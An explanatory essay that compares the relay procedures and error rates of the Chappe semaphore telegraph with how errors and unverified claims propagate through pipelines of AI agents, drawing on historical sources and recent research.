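# Passing messages through relays: the Chappe semaphore telegraph and chains of AI agents

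## Two kinds of relay: semaphore towers and AI agents

The Chappe telegraph, designed by the engineer Claude Chappe and his brothers, was a network of signal towers that carried the French government's dispatches from 1794 to the 1850s. Each tower had a set of jointed arms on its roof. An operator watched the neighbouring tower through a telescope and set his tower's arms to match, and the operator at the next tower did the same. Until the electric telegraph arrived, nothing else moved a complicated message across France as fast.

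Many AI systems now work in a similar line. One program reads a request and writes something, a second acts on what the first wrote, and a third acts on what the second wrote. In both systems, a *relay* is a person or program that receives a message from one neighbour and passes it, or something made from it, to the next. Each step from one relay to the next is a *hop*. The final recipient usually sees only what the last relay sent.

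### The French network

The revolutionary government wanted the telegraph for war. In August 1793 the National Convention, the assembly then ruling France, voted 58,400 francs for a line of fifteen stations from Paris to Lille, near the northern front. The line opened in the summer of 1794, and its first telegram, on 15 August, reported that French troops had retaken the town of Le Quesnoy. ETHW's *France Builds Visual Telegraph* gives the line fifteen stations, while Selleri (2017), in *Claude Chappe and the First Telecommunication Network (Without Electricity)*, counts eighteen, over 190 km. The Convention had voted for fifteen, so perhaps the builders found they needed more.

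Stations stood on hills, church belfries and purpose-built towers, roughly 5 to 15 km apart. Lines ran from Paris to Strasbourg and Brest before 1800, and under Napoleon they extended as far as Amsterdam, Mainz and Venice. After his fall the network shrank to France's borders, but it kept growing within them. By 1844 it had 534 stations and about 5,000 km of line. Field (1994), in *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855*, puts the workforce in 1833 at about 1,000 operators, under 34 inspectors and 20 directors. By the timings Field uses, a message of 35 signals took about eighteen minutes to travel from Paris to Lille in good conditions.

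Almost all of this traffic was official. Field describes the telegraph as an instrument of war and diplomacy that became an instrument of administration in peacetime. Chappe had proposed selling the service to merchants and bankers and sending an approved news bulletin to the provinces. The state adopted only his suggestion to telegraph the national lottery results, because local speculators had been taking their own bets between the closing of the official betting office and the arrival of the winning numbers. Traders had no official way to get Paris prices early, and in the 1830s two brothers in Bordeaux bribed operators to get them.

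Officials made major decisions based on messages from the towers. When Austrian troops crossed into Bavaria on 10 April 1809, the Strasbourg station alerted Napoleon in Paris. He was at the front by 16 April, according to the historical essay *Far Writer*.

The system's weaknesses were physical. Rain, fog, smoke and snow hid the arms, darkness stopped nearly all traffic, and in bad conditions a message could take days. Electric wires had none of these problems and needed staff only where people sent or received messages. France began, somewhat reluctantly, to replace the towers in 1846. Its first electric telegraph moved two miniature arms on the face of a receiver, which let the service keep its old code books. Field dates the end of the French network to 1855, though the army used the towers in the Crimean War and Algeria kept them for longer. Selleri writes that the last three optical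 stations came down only in 1881.

### Agents, handoffs and pipelines

A *language model* is a program, trained on text, that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. An *agent* is a language model given a task, and often tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system, so that its output leads to actions. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can refund a customer, while a chatbot without that access can only write that the customer should be refunded.

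Suppose a customer emails a shop to complain that a parcel arrived broken. One agent reads the email and writes a summary of the complaint. A second agent compares the summary with the shop's refund policy and writes a recommendation. A third agent reads the recommendation and pays the refund. This is an *agent pipeline*, a series of agents in which each works on the output of the one before. A *handoff* is a point where one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Unless the designer arranges otherwise, the third agent never receives the customer's email.

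*PCM* (2026), a proposal for making messages between agents checkable, works through a similar case. One agent asks another to refund $120 on an order and adds that a person named Alice has approved refunds of up to $200 for it. The second agent can read this claim, but whether it is true depends on facts outside the message, so the agent needs some way to check Alice's approval before it pays.

A relay in a pipeline of AI agents can be as simple as a single call to a language model, with no memory of any earlier call. Cao and Dou (2026) ran claims through five stages of this kind in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In the simplest version of their experiment, each stage passed only its text to the next. Some of their pipelines used the same model at all five stages, and others used five different models in a fixed order.

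Pipelines of AI agents seem to be in ordinary commercial use and spreading quickly, but a good estimate of their share of AI work is harder to find. The software company Databricks reported in 2026 that use of multi-agent workflows had grown by 327% in four months, based on data from 20,000 organisations. This figure doesn't show how many organisations used them to begin with. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed people who build agents. Of the 111 who said what stage their systems had reached, 82% put them in production or in a pilot. Only 35 gave numbers of users. About a quarter of their systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million people a day, while 43% had users in the hundreds. The survey includes agents that work alone, and people who build agents are the most likely to have one running. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) calls sequential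 pipelines the dominant architecture for complex, high-stakes AI tasks but offers no count.

### Copying, truth and trust

Three questions about a relayed message are easy to confuse: whether the relays copied it faithfully, whether it was true at the start, and how much the receiver trusts it.

In 1799, just after the coup that brought him to power, Napoleon telegraphed the message "Paris is quiet, and the good citizens are content." Even if every tower on the line had copied it perfectly, the official at the far end would have learned only what Napoleon wanted the provinces to hear. He would have needed another source to find out whether Paris was quiet.

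The same separation appears in experiments with language models. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed short work briefs along a chain of small models, each of which had to reissue the whole brief. After the third hop, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one. Three hops later, 83% to 100% of the chains still had the wrong name, depending on the format of the messages, so the relays were copying accurately but passing on a mistake. Nothing else in the brief implied the right name, so no relay could have restored it from the text alone.

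Copying and truth therefore need separate tests. A *copy check* tests whether a relay passed on what it received, whether or not it was true. A *source check* compares the message with the original document or fact. Cryptographic signatures prove who sent a message, but they don't replace a source check either, because an agent can sign a false statement with a genuine key, as *PCM* points out. Sometimes nobody can say whether the original claim was true. Cao and Dou deliberately chose such claims, taking them from a fact-checking collection in which the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them.

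A receiver, whether an official or a program, trusts a message to the extent that it acts on the message without testing it. This definition describes behaviour, so it does not require a program to have beliefs. Trust can rise along a chain while the evidence stays the same. *Trust accumulation* is the growth of trust in a claim because successive relays accepted it, whether or not any of them tested it.

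Singh and Pawar give an example in which a research agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, and a writing agent attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. A reviewing agent with no access to the source documents then approves the report as soundly reasoned.

The initial error is a *hallucination*, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. The agents then add a calculation, an explanation and an approval to it without checking Boeing's accounts. The report was internally consistent, but that was all the reviewing agent could establish.

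Instructions can make this worse. Cao and Dou told every agent in their pipelines to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one, but gave the agents no new evidence to check claims against. They say this openly, since they were studying what happens to unsupported claims. But a manager who knew only the instructions might well think the fifth summary had been checked five times.

### What the relay can read

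The operator in a Chappe tower could not have approved a dispatch in this way, because the code books were secret and he could not read it. He knew a few *service signals* for running the line, such as those for a break due to fog or the cancelling of the previous signal, but he did not know what the others meant. At a few *divisional stations*, such as Orléans, staff decoded dispatches and encoded them again before sending them on. Everywhere else on the line, an operator could misread an angle or miss a signal, but he did not know enough to shorten a dispatch, smooth its wording or fill a gap with something plausible.

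The most important difference between the two systems is that an agent interprets its input and writes something new, which is usually why it is in the pipeline. The analyst agent in the Boeing example did its task, which was to calculate changes from the figures it received rather than copy them. Once the wrong figure had gone into a percentage, and the percentage into a sentence about supply chains, there was no longer a single item to compare with the original.

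This also makes faithful copying harder to define. Two towers either show the same arm position or they don't. A good summary leaves things out on purpose, so a mismatch between input and output may be what the user wanted. Cao and Dou had to use another language model to judge whether each output kept the meaning of the original claim, added to it, lost part of it, contradicted it or strayed from it entirely. They tuned that model on 145 outputs whose labels a person had reviewed. This is a reasonable way to measure fidelity, but the model's judgments are interpretations too, and some are wrong.

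Language models can be good at copying. When Zeng used a strong model and told it to pass on the complete brief each time, at least 97.3% of the facts were still recoverable after six hops, in every message format. Zeng attributes the much heavier losses in some other experiments to relays having to transform the content, though a weak model can lose a good deal even when it only has to copy. The briefs were short and contained just twelve invented facts each, so the result may not carry over to a long and untidy document. Still, it suggests that a designer can get an agent to behave fairly like a tower operator, although most pipelines require agents to do something other than copy.

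Reading the messages also has an advantage. An agent can in principle flag a cost figure that looks too high or a refund larger than the order, whereas a tower operator would have passed on an absurd dispatch as readily as a sensible one. Experiments are needed to show how often agents do this. An agent that can change a message to correct it can also introduce plausible errors.

No published work appears to compare the Chappe telegraph with chains of AI agents. Historians have compared it with digital communication. Field analyses its capacity using Claude Shannon's information theory, and Holzmann and Pehrson, in *The Early History of Data Networks*, treat optical telegraphs as the first nationwide data networks. In the nearest thing to a modern reconstruction, *A Historical Twist on Long-Range Wireless*, Rady, Muñoz and colleagues (2022) hung eleven battery-powered radio devices under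 helium balloons at the sites of former Chappe towers and sent data over 103 km in ten hops. Each device forwarded what it received from the previous one, much as the operators had, and did not need to interpret it.

Researchers who work on agents tend to compare them to the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a sentence around a circle, rather than to the semaphore. Zeng calls multi-agent systems "at bottom, relay systems", but does not compare them to the semaphore. Comparing semaphore towers with AI agents means joining two separate literatures, and the parallels are inferences that neither literature has tested.

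## How a Chappe station copied and checked a signal

A tower operator did not need to understand a signal, but he had to reproduce it and check that the next operator did the same before he could finish his own signal. Around 1840 this took about twenty seconds per signal at each tower, according to a study of the lines' written records that Field cites.

The apparatus on the roof had three moving parts. A crossbar about 4.6 metres long turned on a pivot at its centre, and an arm about two metres long turned on a hinge at each end. The builders painted the parts black to stand out against the sky and slatted them like a Venetian blind to let the wind through. Low sun could shine between the slats and spoil the outline, so they set the slats in half of the crossbar's sections at a different angle to keep at least half the bar dark.

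Inside the station, the operator turned a smaller model of the same three parts, and pulleys and cables moved the large ones to match. He could tell what his tower was showing by looking at his controls. Ratchets let him lock each arm in steps of 45 degrees.

### One signal through one tower

Suppose a dispatch is on its way from Paris to Lille. Operator B stands between operator A, on the Paris side, and operator C, on the Lille side. In Field's account, one signal passes through B's tower like this:

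1. Through one telescope, B sees that A has slanted his crossbar and set his two arms at angles to it. The slant means that the signal is unfinished.
2. B slants his own crossbar and sets his arms to the same angles.
3. A, who has been watching B, sees the copy and turns his crossbar to the horizontal or the vertical. This completes A's signal, and B notes which way the bar went.
4. B looks through the other telescope, towards C. When C has copied the angles of the arms, B turns his crossbar the way A turned his.
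5. B draws the completed signal in a logbook, if his tower keeps one, and looks back at A for the next.

The operator had to check that the next station copied the signal correctly and "set an error signal if it failed to do so", according to Holzmann and Pehrson, quoted in History of Information's *The Optical Telegraph*.

C's copy moved the signal one tower closer to Lille and showed B that C had received it, so C did not need to send a separate acknowledgement. B could not take A's next signal until he had completed the present one, and he could not complete it until C had copied it. If C was slow, B had to wait, then A, and eventually the operator in Paris. Network engineers call this flow control. No operator had to remember a queue of signals, and several signals could still be on the line at once, at different towers.

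At each hop, the person who had sent the signal checked the next station's copy, which made sense because he knew what it should look like. If B misread A's signal, only A could catch the mistake. B could not find it by comparing C's arms with his own, since C would have copied the misreading. The check worked as long as A looked carefully and could see well. Haze that made A's arms hard for B to read would probably make B's arms hard for A to read too.

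The procedure also seems to have had a small gap. When B confirmed C's copy in step 4, he checked only the two arms. C's crossbar was still slanted, and C would turn it to the horizontal or the vertical only after the operator beyond him had copied the arms. If C then turned it the wrong way, he produced a different signal. B could catch this only by looking at C again, when he also had A's next signal to read.

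At towers with two operators, one watched through the telescope and called out the signal while the other worked the controls. The calls used just seven words. An arm at 45, 90 or 135 degrees above the crossbar was *cinq*, *dix* or *quinze ciel* (five, ten or fifteen sky), and the same angles below it were *cinq*, *dix* or *quinze terre* (ground). An arm folded back along the crossbar was *fermé* (closed). The caller added *perpen* if the crossbar was vertical and nothing if it was horizontal. So "dix ciel quinze terre" described one complete signal. Field considers these calls a possible source of error, because the second man set the signal from what he heard rather than what he saw.

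### Ninety-eight shapes

The arms and crossbar moved in steps of 45 degrees, so each arm could take eight positions and the crossbar four, giving 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 shapes. The Chappe brothers chose 45 degrees after laying protractors over their telescope lenses and finding that smaller differences were too hard to read at ten kilometres or more.

The brothers then gave up many of the 256 combinations. An arm stretched straight out in line with the crossbar looked too much like an arm folded back along it. Both appeared through the telescope as a straight line, so the observer had to tell them apart by length, which is harder than judging an angle. The brothers dropped the stretched position, leaving seven per arm. Field presents this as a finding from their experiments, while Selleri writes that Chappe had noticed operators misreading aligned arms during transmissions. Completed signals also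 never used a slanted crossbar, which left two crossbar positions and 7 × 7 × 2 = 98 signals.

This protection took away nearly a quarter of the brothers' shapes but only about 5% of the information each signal could carry. Keeping the stretched position would have given them 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 shapes instead of 98. Information is usually measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely choices, so a signal chosen from 128 shapes carries 7 bits and one chosen from 98 carries about 6.6.

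Six of the 98 were service signals, and the other 92 carried dispatches. Besides fog and cancellations, the service signals covered, across the system's life, such things as the start and end of a transmission and a break of anything from a quarter of an hour to two hours. The Musée des arts et métiers' *Le télégraphe de Chappe*, a booklet for schools, adds separate signals for a small breakdown and a large one. This is more than six meanings, but the line had another way to mark its own business. An operator who slanted his crossbar to the left, instead of to the right, announced a message about the administration or repair of the line. (The museum has left and right the other way round, perhaps because they swap when you look at a tower from the other side.)

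In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on communication protocols, Holzmann (1991) found little on record about the Chappe system's procedures. He asked what an operator was supposed to do if two messages arrived at once from opposite directions. According to Field, every dispatch began with a signal for its priority. Urgent dispatches went before ordinary ones, whichever direction they came from, and between two of equal rank the one from Paris went first.

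### Two signals for a word

The first code, used on the Lille line in 1794, had ten shapes, one for each digit. The code book listed 9,999 words, phrases and places, and 90% of them took four signals each. Typically only two or three messages a day got from Paris to Lille, and the Committee of Public Safety, which was running the war, complained. According to the website History-Computer, poor visibility was also causing too many transmission errors. Chappe considered adding towers, lengthening the crossbar to nearly 15 metres, or using seven arms, as the mathematician Gaspard Monge had recommended. He then decided that the main fault was in the code.

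The new code book of 1795 had 92 pages with 92 entries on each, or 8,464 entries. One signal gave the page and a second gave the entry. Chappe later added books of phrases and of names. The phrase book needed three signals per entry, according to the Association Musée du Génie (2024), the society of a French military engineering museum. According to the museum booklet, the service merged its books into one in 1830 to simplify and speed up the work.

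Suppose a clerk wants to send the word "reinforcements" and finds it in his codebook on page 14, at entry 37. (The page, the entry and the two shapes are invented, but the procedure is real.) He writes down the signal for 14, *dix ciel quinze terre*, and then the signal for 37, *cinq ciel quinze terre perpen*. The operators pass these two shapes along the line. In Lille, the director of the station opens his copy of the book at page 14, finds entry 37 and writes "reinforcements".

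Suppose one operator sets *dix terre* instead of *quinze terre* in the signal for the entry, and the man behind him does not notice. *Cinq ciel dix terre perpen* is also a valid signal, perhaps the one for 36. The director in Lille finds entry 36 on page 14 and writes down the word there. If the operator had made his mistake in the page signal instead, the director would have read entry 37 on some other page. Either way, he gets a real word from the book and has no sign that it is wrong.

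A message signal could be misread as any of 97 other shapes. Of these, 91 were also message signals, and the other six were service signals, which would at least have looked odd in the middle of a dispatch. If all misreadings were equally likely, about 94% would have produced another valid message signal. Real misreadings were surely not spread so evenly, since neighbouring angles are easier to confuse, but this would not have made errors much easier to detect.

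Errors do much less harm in ordinary writing. Field points out that a reader can recover most text even with every vowel missing, because the remaining letters make the missing ones easier to guess. Chappe removed most of this redundancy by giving whole words and phrases two signals each. This made the telegraph fast enough to be useful, but a wrong signal no longer stood out as a misspelling does. Computers deal with a similar problem by adding a check digit. In the scheme Field describes, every eight binary digits get a ninth that makes the sum even, so an odd sum means something has changed. Chappe could have added a check signal to every pair, but each dispatch would have been half as long again.

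The only remaining check was whether the dispatch made sense. A director who could read it might well notice the word "bishop" where the sentence called for "battalion", but he would be much less likely to notice the wrong regiment, or 3,000 men in place of 2,000.

### Who was watching the operators

Only people with the code book could check whether a dispatch made sense. The Association Musée du Génie writes that until about 1806 only the directors at the two ends of a line had the book. On the eastern line, finished in 1798, these were the directors at Paris and Strasbourg. The director at Metz, between them, then received a copy. If this is right, for about eight years a wrong word on that line could reach the far end without passing anyone who could read it.

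Later there were more such readers. According to Selin's *Napoleonic Telecommunications*, every tenth to fifteenth tower was a divisional station. Another 2024 bulletin of the Association Musée du Génie describes how the director at Tours, on the Bordeaux line, decoded each dispatch and sent it out again expressly to remove errors. He presumably asked for a repeat of anything that made no sense, although he could also have guessed. Tower operators compared shapes, so a wrong shape that two of them had let through would look normal to the operators further down the line. The director could notice the error if the decoded words didn't fit together.

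The service needed records to find out where a mistake had come in, but historians disagree about who kept them. Holzmann and Pehrson write that operators recorded every signal in a logbook as soon as it was complete. The operators drew each signal as a small picture, because there was no system of letters or numbers for the positions. Field says that operators wrote signals down "in some instances", and cites the historian Geoffrey Wilson, who held that only divisional stations did so. Wilson thought this made the French lines much faster than the Prussian ones, where every station kept a record. Practice may have varied by period or line.

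If A, B and C all kept logbooks, an inspector tracing a fault could compare their drawings and see that the signal had changed between B and C. If just the divisional stations kept records, he would know only that it had changed somewhere in a stretch of ten or fifteen towers.

Field's figures for 1833 work out to about 30 operators per inspector, or roughly fifteen towers with two men in each. In August of that year, a royal ordinance combined the service's rules into one general regulation, according to an 1872 text published by the ITU, the international telecommunications body.

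The operators were mostly local men, and the service preferred army veterans, some of whom took the job in place of a pension. The museum booklet says they could not read. Field quotes a regulation requiring them to read and write, but adds that an intelligent man could have done the job without being able to, since calling out and drawing angles doesn't require literacy.

In 1819 Norwich Duff, a young British naval officer, asked the operator of the tower at Clermont-en-Argonne about his job. The man earned 25 sous a day and had to be there from first light until dark. He and his one colleague were fined five sous for every minute they left a signal unanswered, so five minutes of inattention cost them as much as one man earned in a day. At 20 sous to the franc, he earned about 456 francs for a full year, far less than the 1,200 that Alexandre Dumas gave the telegraph operator in *The Count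 of Monte Cristo*.

Operators were fined for delay, which their neighbours could see at once. The fine gave them a strong reason to answer quickly, but a man in a hurry is more likely to set the wrong angle. Duff doesn't mention a fine for copying a signal wrongly, though there may have been one.

Some towers had a single operator. Selin gives every station two, while Field, whose article covers the whole period from 1793 to 1855, gives one or two. A lone operator could not mishear a colleague, but he had to read A, set the arms and check C himself, and could look through only one telescope at a time. The museum booklet mentions rest breaks of a quarter of an hour to an hour to spare the operators' eyes. According to Field, one drunken or careless operator could shut down a line of 85 stations. This could happen because each tower had to wait for the next. Waiting held the whole line to the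 pace of its slowest operator, but it also prevented signals from being lost when he fell behind.

### How fast it was

Two different times often appear as "the speed" of the telegraph. One is how long the first signal took to reach the end of the line. The other is how long the whole dispatch took, which is what mattered to the person waiting for it. The figures for Paris to Lille also come from different dates:

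| Date | Towers | First signal | Whole dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original line, opened 1794 | 15 | 9 minutes | about 32 minutes for 36 signals |
| 1823 | 22 | 2 minutes | not given |
| 1840 | 22 | 2 minutes | not given |
| About 1840 | 22 | about 31 seconds | about 18 minutes for 35 signals |

History of Information's figures for the original line imply that signals arrived about every 40 seconds after the first one. Selleri gives a somewhat slower starting rate of one signal a minute. In the 1795 code, a dispatch of 36 signals would have held at most 18 words or phrases.

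The 1823 time comes from a newspaper report that Selin quotes, and the 1840 time from the museum booklet. They are probably not independent. The booklet gives the same times as the newspaper for Lille, Brest and Toulon, and six minutes instead of six and a half for Strasbourg. Duff's operator also said six minutes for Strasbourg in 1819, so these may be times for good conditions that the service often quoted. The booklet even gives two minutes to Lille for 1794, when the line still used the slow first code.

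On Field's timings, the dispatch of 35 signals would take about twelve minutes to reach Lille, not the eighteen that Field calculates. Following the historian Etienne L'Hôpital, Field allows twenty seconds to compose and complete a signal and half a second for it to pass from one tower to the next. With 22 towers, one signal takes 31 seconds, and Field multiplies this by 35. That multiplication assumes that each signal reached Lille before Paris began the next one, but in the cycle that Field describes, Paris could begin the next signal once the neighbouring tower had copied the last. The half second is also hard to believe, since an operator had to see the arms move and then move those on his own tower. The two-minute figure allows about five seconds per tower, which seems more realistic.

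Estimates of the working rate mostly fall between two and four signals a minute. Selin gives 20 to 30 seconds per signal, and Holzmann 15 to 20 seconds. Holzmann's range looks optimistic, because according to a nineteenth-century history of the service quoted by Field, only excellent operators in exceptional conditions could manage three signals a minute. Operators working at that speed also made more errors.

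### Fog and unfinished dispatches

In practice, the weather mattered more than any of this. Interior Ministry statistics for 1842 and 1843, reported by the Association Musée du Génie, show that 64% of dispatches arrived on the day they were sent, falling to 33% in winter. History-Computer reports that an average of 97% of messages got through at the first attempt in August and 16% in December, but names no source or year. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, but the ministry's are safer to use.

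In fog, an operator could signal that the line was suspended, and the dispatch stopped where it was. A messenger could then carry it to a divisional station with clearer weather, where the staff had the code and could send it onward.

Delay could make a correct dispatch useless. On 10 April 1809, the day Austrian troops crossed into Bavaria, Napoleon sent orders by telegraph from Paris to his chief of staff, Berthier, at Strasbourg. If the Austrians attacked before 15 April, Berthier was to concentrate the troops at Augsburg and Donauwörth. The operators may have copied every signal correctly, but fog delayed the message until 16 April. Napoleon was also sending orders by courier, so Berthier received them out of sequence. Selin writes that Berthier finally told Napoleon he needed to join the army in person.

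A dispatch that stopped halfway could be worse than one that came late. The science writer Dionysius Lardner told a story about the British line from Plymouth to London during the Napoleonic Wars. The words "Wellington defeated" arrived before fog closed in, and the rest, "the French at Salamanca," came through the next day. Lardner's book came out some fifty years after the battle, and the story is suspiciously neat, but it is possible. Checking each signal against the one before would not have helped, because every signal was correct. The receiver needed to know that more was coming. The French service had signals for the start and end of a transmission, so a director who had not seen the end signal had good reason to wait.

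No measured rate of copying errors seems to survive for the French lines. Field gives none, and the percentages for August, December and the winter of 1842–43 describe delays, not mistakes. Holzmann remarks that people did not always document the problems of early systems as diligently as their features. The service clearly expected errors, since it had an error signal and paid a director at Tours to decode and correct dispatches, but this is consistent with one wrong signal in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Any figure for how often operators copied wrongly is therefore an assumption, though somebody could count the errors by comparing two neighbouring towers' records of the same day, if such records still exist.

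## How errors grow with the number of relays

Nobody knows how often Chappe's operators miscopied a signal, but the chance of an error in a dispatch grows with the number of towers. A dispatch contains many signals and every tower has to copy all of them, so even very careful operators would spoil many dispatches on a long line.

### From one copying to 540

Suppose an operator miscopies a signal with probability p, so he copies it correctly with probability 1 − p. If the next operator is equally careful, and the two men's mistakes are unrelated, both copy it correctly with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Each further copying multiplies the result by 1 − p again. The chance that a message survives N copyings is therefore

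(1 − p)^N

N is the total number of times a signal is copied, so it depends on the length of the dispatch as well as the number of stations. If 15 stations each set all 36 signals of a dispatch, N is 540. At a hypothetical rate of one error per thousand copyings, the chance that the whole dispatch arrives intact is 0.999^540, or about 58%.

Now suppose that the neighbouring operator catches a share d of the errors and has them corrected. An error gets through only if one man makes it and the other misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). The chance of an intact dispatch becomes

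(1 − p(1 − d))^N

If checks catch 95% of errors (also an invented figure), one uncorrected error remains per 20,000 copyings.

| Stations | Copyings | Intact without checks | Intact if checks catch 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540 | 58% | 97% |
| 100 | 3,600 | 3% | 84% |

A line of 100 stations would have been only a little longer than the 85-station line that Field mentions.

For small p, the first formula is very close to e^(−pN). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives both expressions for a language model that reasons in N steps, and proves that the true chance of success is never higher than e^(−pN). The expected number of errors is pN, which is 0.54 on the short line and 3.6 on the long one, so halving the error rate helps about as much as halving the number of stations. The chance of an intact message falls to one half when pN reaches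 about 0.69. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake.

The formula with checks assumes that someone corrects every error that a check catches. That assumption can fail badly with agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read the full records of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error, so those warnings added nothing to d. The sample can't show how large d is for agents in general, because it contains only failed runs, and a run in which a check worked would probably have succeeded.

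A designer can also lower p by running each step several times and passing on the most common answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of runs needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Suppose each step has ten possible wrong answers, the right answer is 50 percentage points more likely than any of them, and the whole chain may fail at most 1% of the time. The proof's bound shows that 93 runs per step are enough for a chain of 100 steps, and 129 are enough for 10,000 steps. However, the runs must be independent, and the right answer must be the most likely one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, the vote will select that mistake.

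### Chains of witnesses

In 1699, about a century before the telegraph, two clergymen used different rules to calculate how fast a story loses credibility as it passes from one witness to the next, and both published their results.

The first was John Craig, a Scottish mathematician who wanted to know how long the Gospel story would remain believable. In *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*, the French translation of his Latin book, Craig added the same amount of suspicion for each witness, a tenth of the credibility that the original historian had passed on, so nothing remained by the eleventh witness. He also added suspicion for the passage of time. With four evangelists as the historians, he calculated that the story would have lost its force around AD 800 if people had passed it on only by word of mouth, and that the written version would last until 3150. He concluded that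 Christ would have to return before then.

The second was George Hooper, who published *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* anonymously. He multiplied instead of adding. If each reporter passes on five sixths of the certainty he received, the second reporter passes on five sixths of five sixths, and so on. Hooper compared this to compound interest. At 6% a year, money due in twelve years is worth about half its face value today. Similarly, a story loses about half its certainty after twelve reporters who each preserve 100/106 of what they receive. If each preserves 100/101, it takes seventy reporters to lose half.

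With a loss of one tenth per witness, the two rules nearly agree after two witnesses, when Craig's leaves 80% and Hooper's leaves 81%. After ten, Craig's leaves nothing and Hooper's leaves 35%. Hooper's rule is the right one for a chain of this kind, because a witness can spoil only what has reached him intact. Craig's "probability" was not a probability in the modern sense, since four historians gave four times as much of it as one. In the short biography *Craig, John*, Dale interprets it as a comparison between how likely the testimony would be if the story were true and if it were false.

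The best-known example comes from *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (translated 1902) by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Twenty witnesses pass on a report, each from the one before, and each is reliable nine times in ten. Laplace gave the report a probability of less than 1/8 (0.9^20, or about 12%). He compared the chain to looking at an object through several panes of glass, and thought historians had paid too little attention to the effect. In a later chapter, *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, he called Craig's analysis faulty.

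Craig had also subtracted credibility for distance. Prevost and Lhuilier replied in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités à la valeur du témoignage* (1797) that only the number of successive witnesses matters, so a witness a thousand miles away loses no credibility if he can communicate by "prompt & sure signals". They may have been thinking of the telegraph, which was then three years old.

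### When a second mistake undoes the first

Multiplying the reliabilities treats a report as lost after the first mistake. Prevost and Lhuilier pointed out that this isn't always right. If the question is yes or no, and one witness turns a true "yes" into a "no", another witness who misreports the "no" restores the truth. For N witnesses who are each right with probability q, Prevost and Lhuilier give the chance that the final answer is true as

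½ × (1 + (2q − 1)^N)

For Laplace's twenty witnesses this is 50.6%, not 12%. That is only slightly better than guessing without having heard any witnesses, which would be right half the time.

Laplace extended the calculation to a question with n possible answers, in a chapter of his treatise on probability. Suppose the report is true with probability y when it reaches a new witness. In Laplace, *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), the probability after that witness is

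qy + (1 − q)(1 − y)/(n − 1)

The first term covers a true report that the witness repeats correctly. The second covers a false report that he happens to change into the true one out of the n − 1 alternatives. The result approaches 1/n, the chance of guessing right, as the chain gets longer. A larger n makes these lucky corrections rarer, so the result approaches the plain product.

The objection therefore matters when there are few possible answers and many mistakes. A Chappe signal had 97 possible misreadings. If all of them were equally likely, lucky corrections would raise the 58% in the earlier example by about 0.002 percentage points. Even if each shape had a single lookalike, so that a second misreading always restored the original, the figure would rise only from 58.3% to 58.5%, because two errors in the same signal are rare at one error per thousand copies.

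A later error should correct an earlier one even less often in ordinary text. Prevost and Lhuilier doubted that their formula applied to complicated facts, because an account can be false in many ways. If an agent miscopies a wrong cost figure, it will almost certainly produce another wrong figure.

### What a relay can add

A relay might also correct a message deliberately, and whether it can do so depends on what it has access to. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, sets the limit. Let X be the original fact or document, Y the message a relay receives, and Z the message it sends on. If the relay sees only Y, and nothing else connects its output to X, then

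I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a relay that receives only its predecessor's output can preserve the information about the source in that output but can't add to it.

In Laplace's example of a chain of witnesses, if yes and no are equally likely at the start, the true answer contains one bit of information. The first witness conveys 0.53 bits of it, the second 0.32, and the twentieth about one ten-thousandth of a bit. These figures account for cases where one witness's error happens to reverse an earlier one.

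Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a simple argument for the corresponding limit on accuracy. An agent that has all the relevant material can do at least as well as one that gets only a summary, because it could write the same summary and then answer exactly as the second agent would. They also tested single agents and multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts, giving both equal allowances of reasoning text. The single agents matched or beat the multi-agent systems, except at the smallest allowance, where neither reasoned usefully.

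The inequality does not apply to a relay that consults the source. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that discuss a body of evidence. The discussion can't gain information about the evidence if the agents read only one another's answers, but it can if one of them goes back to the evidence and finds something the answers left out. The reviewing agent that approved the wrong Boeing figure could have corrected it by opening the accounts.

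A relay may also have knowledge of its own. Suppose the director at Tours decodes a dispatch that sends the wrong regiment to Bordeaux. If he has seen the regiments' marching orders, he can correct the dispatch and so add information that the signals had lost. If he knows only French, he can still change "bishop" to "battalion" where the sentence calls for it. This makes the dispatch more accurate but adds no information in the technical sense, because a reader in Bordeaux could have made the same guess from the same signals. The inequality limits how much a message can reveal about its source to an ideal reader, but a relay can still make the message clearer or more likely to be right.

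### When the assumptions fail

The simple formula assumes that every station has the same error rate. Suppose one of the fifteen stations is in a smoky valley and miscopies one signal in fifty, while the others miscopy one in a thousand. The chance of an intact dispatch falls from 58% to 29%. For unequal rates, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies together each agent's chance of success. Putting the line's true average error rate into the simple formula would also give about 29%, so the formula still works fairly well when stations are unequal. But measuring only a typical station and assuming the rest were like it would wrongly give 58%.

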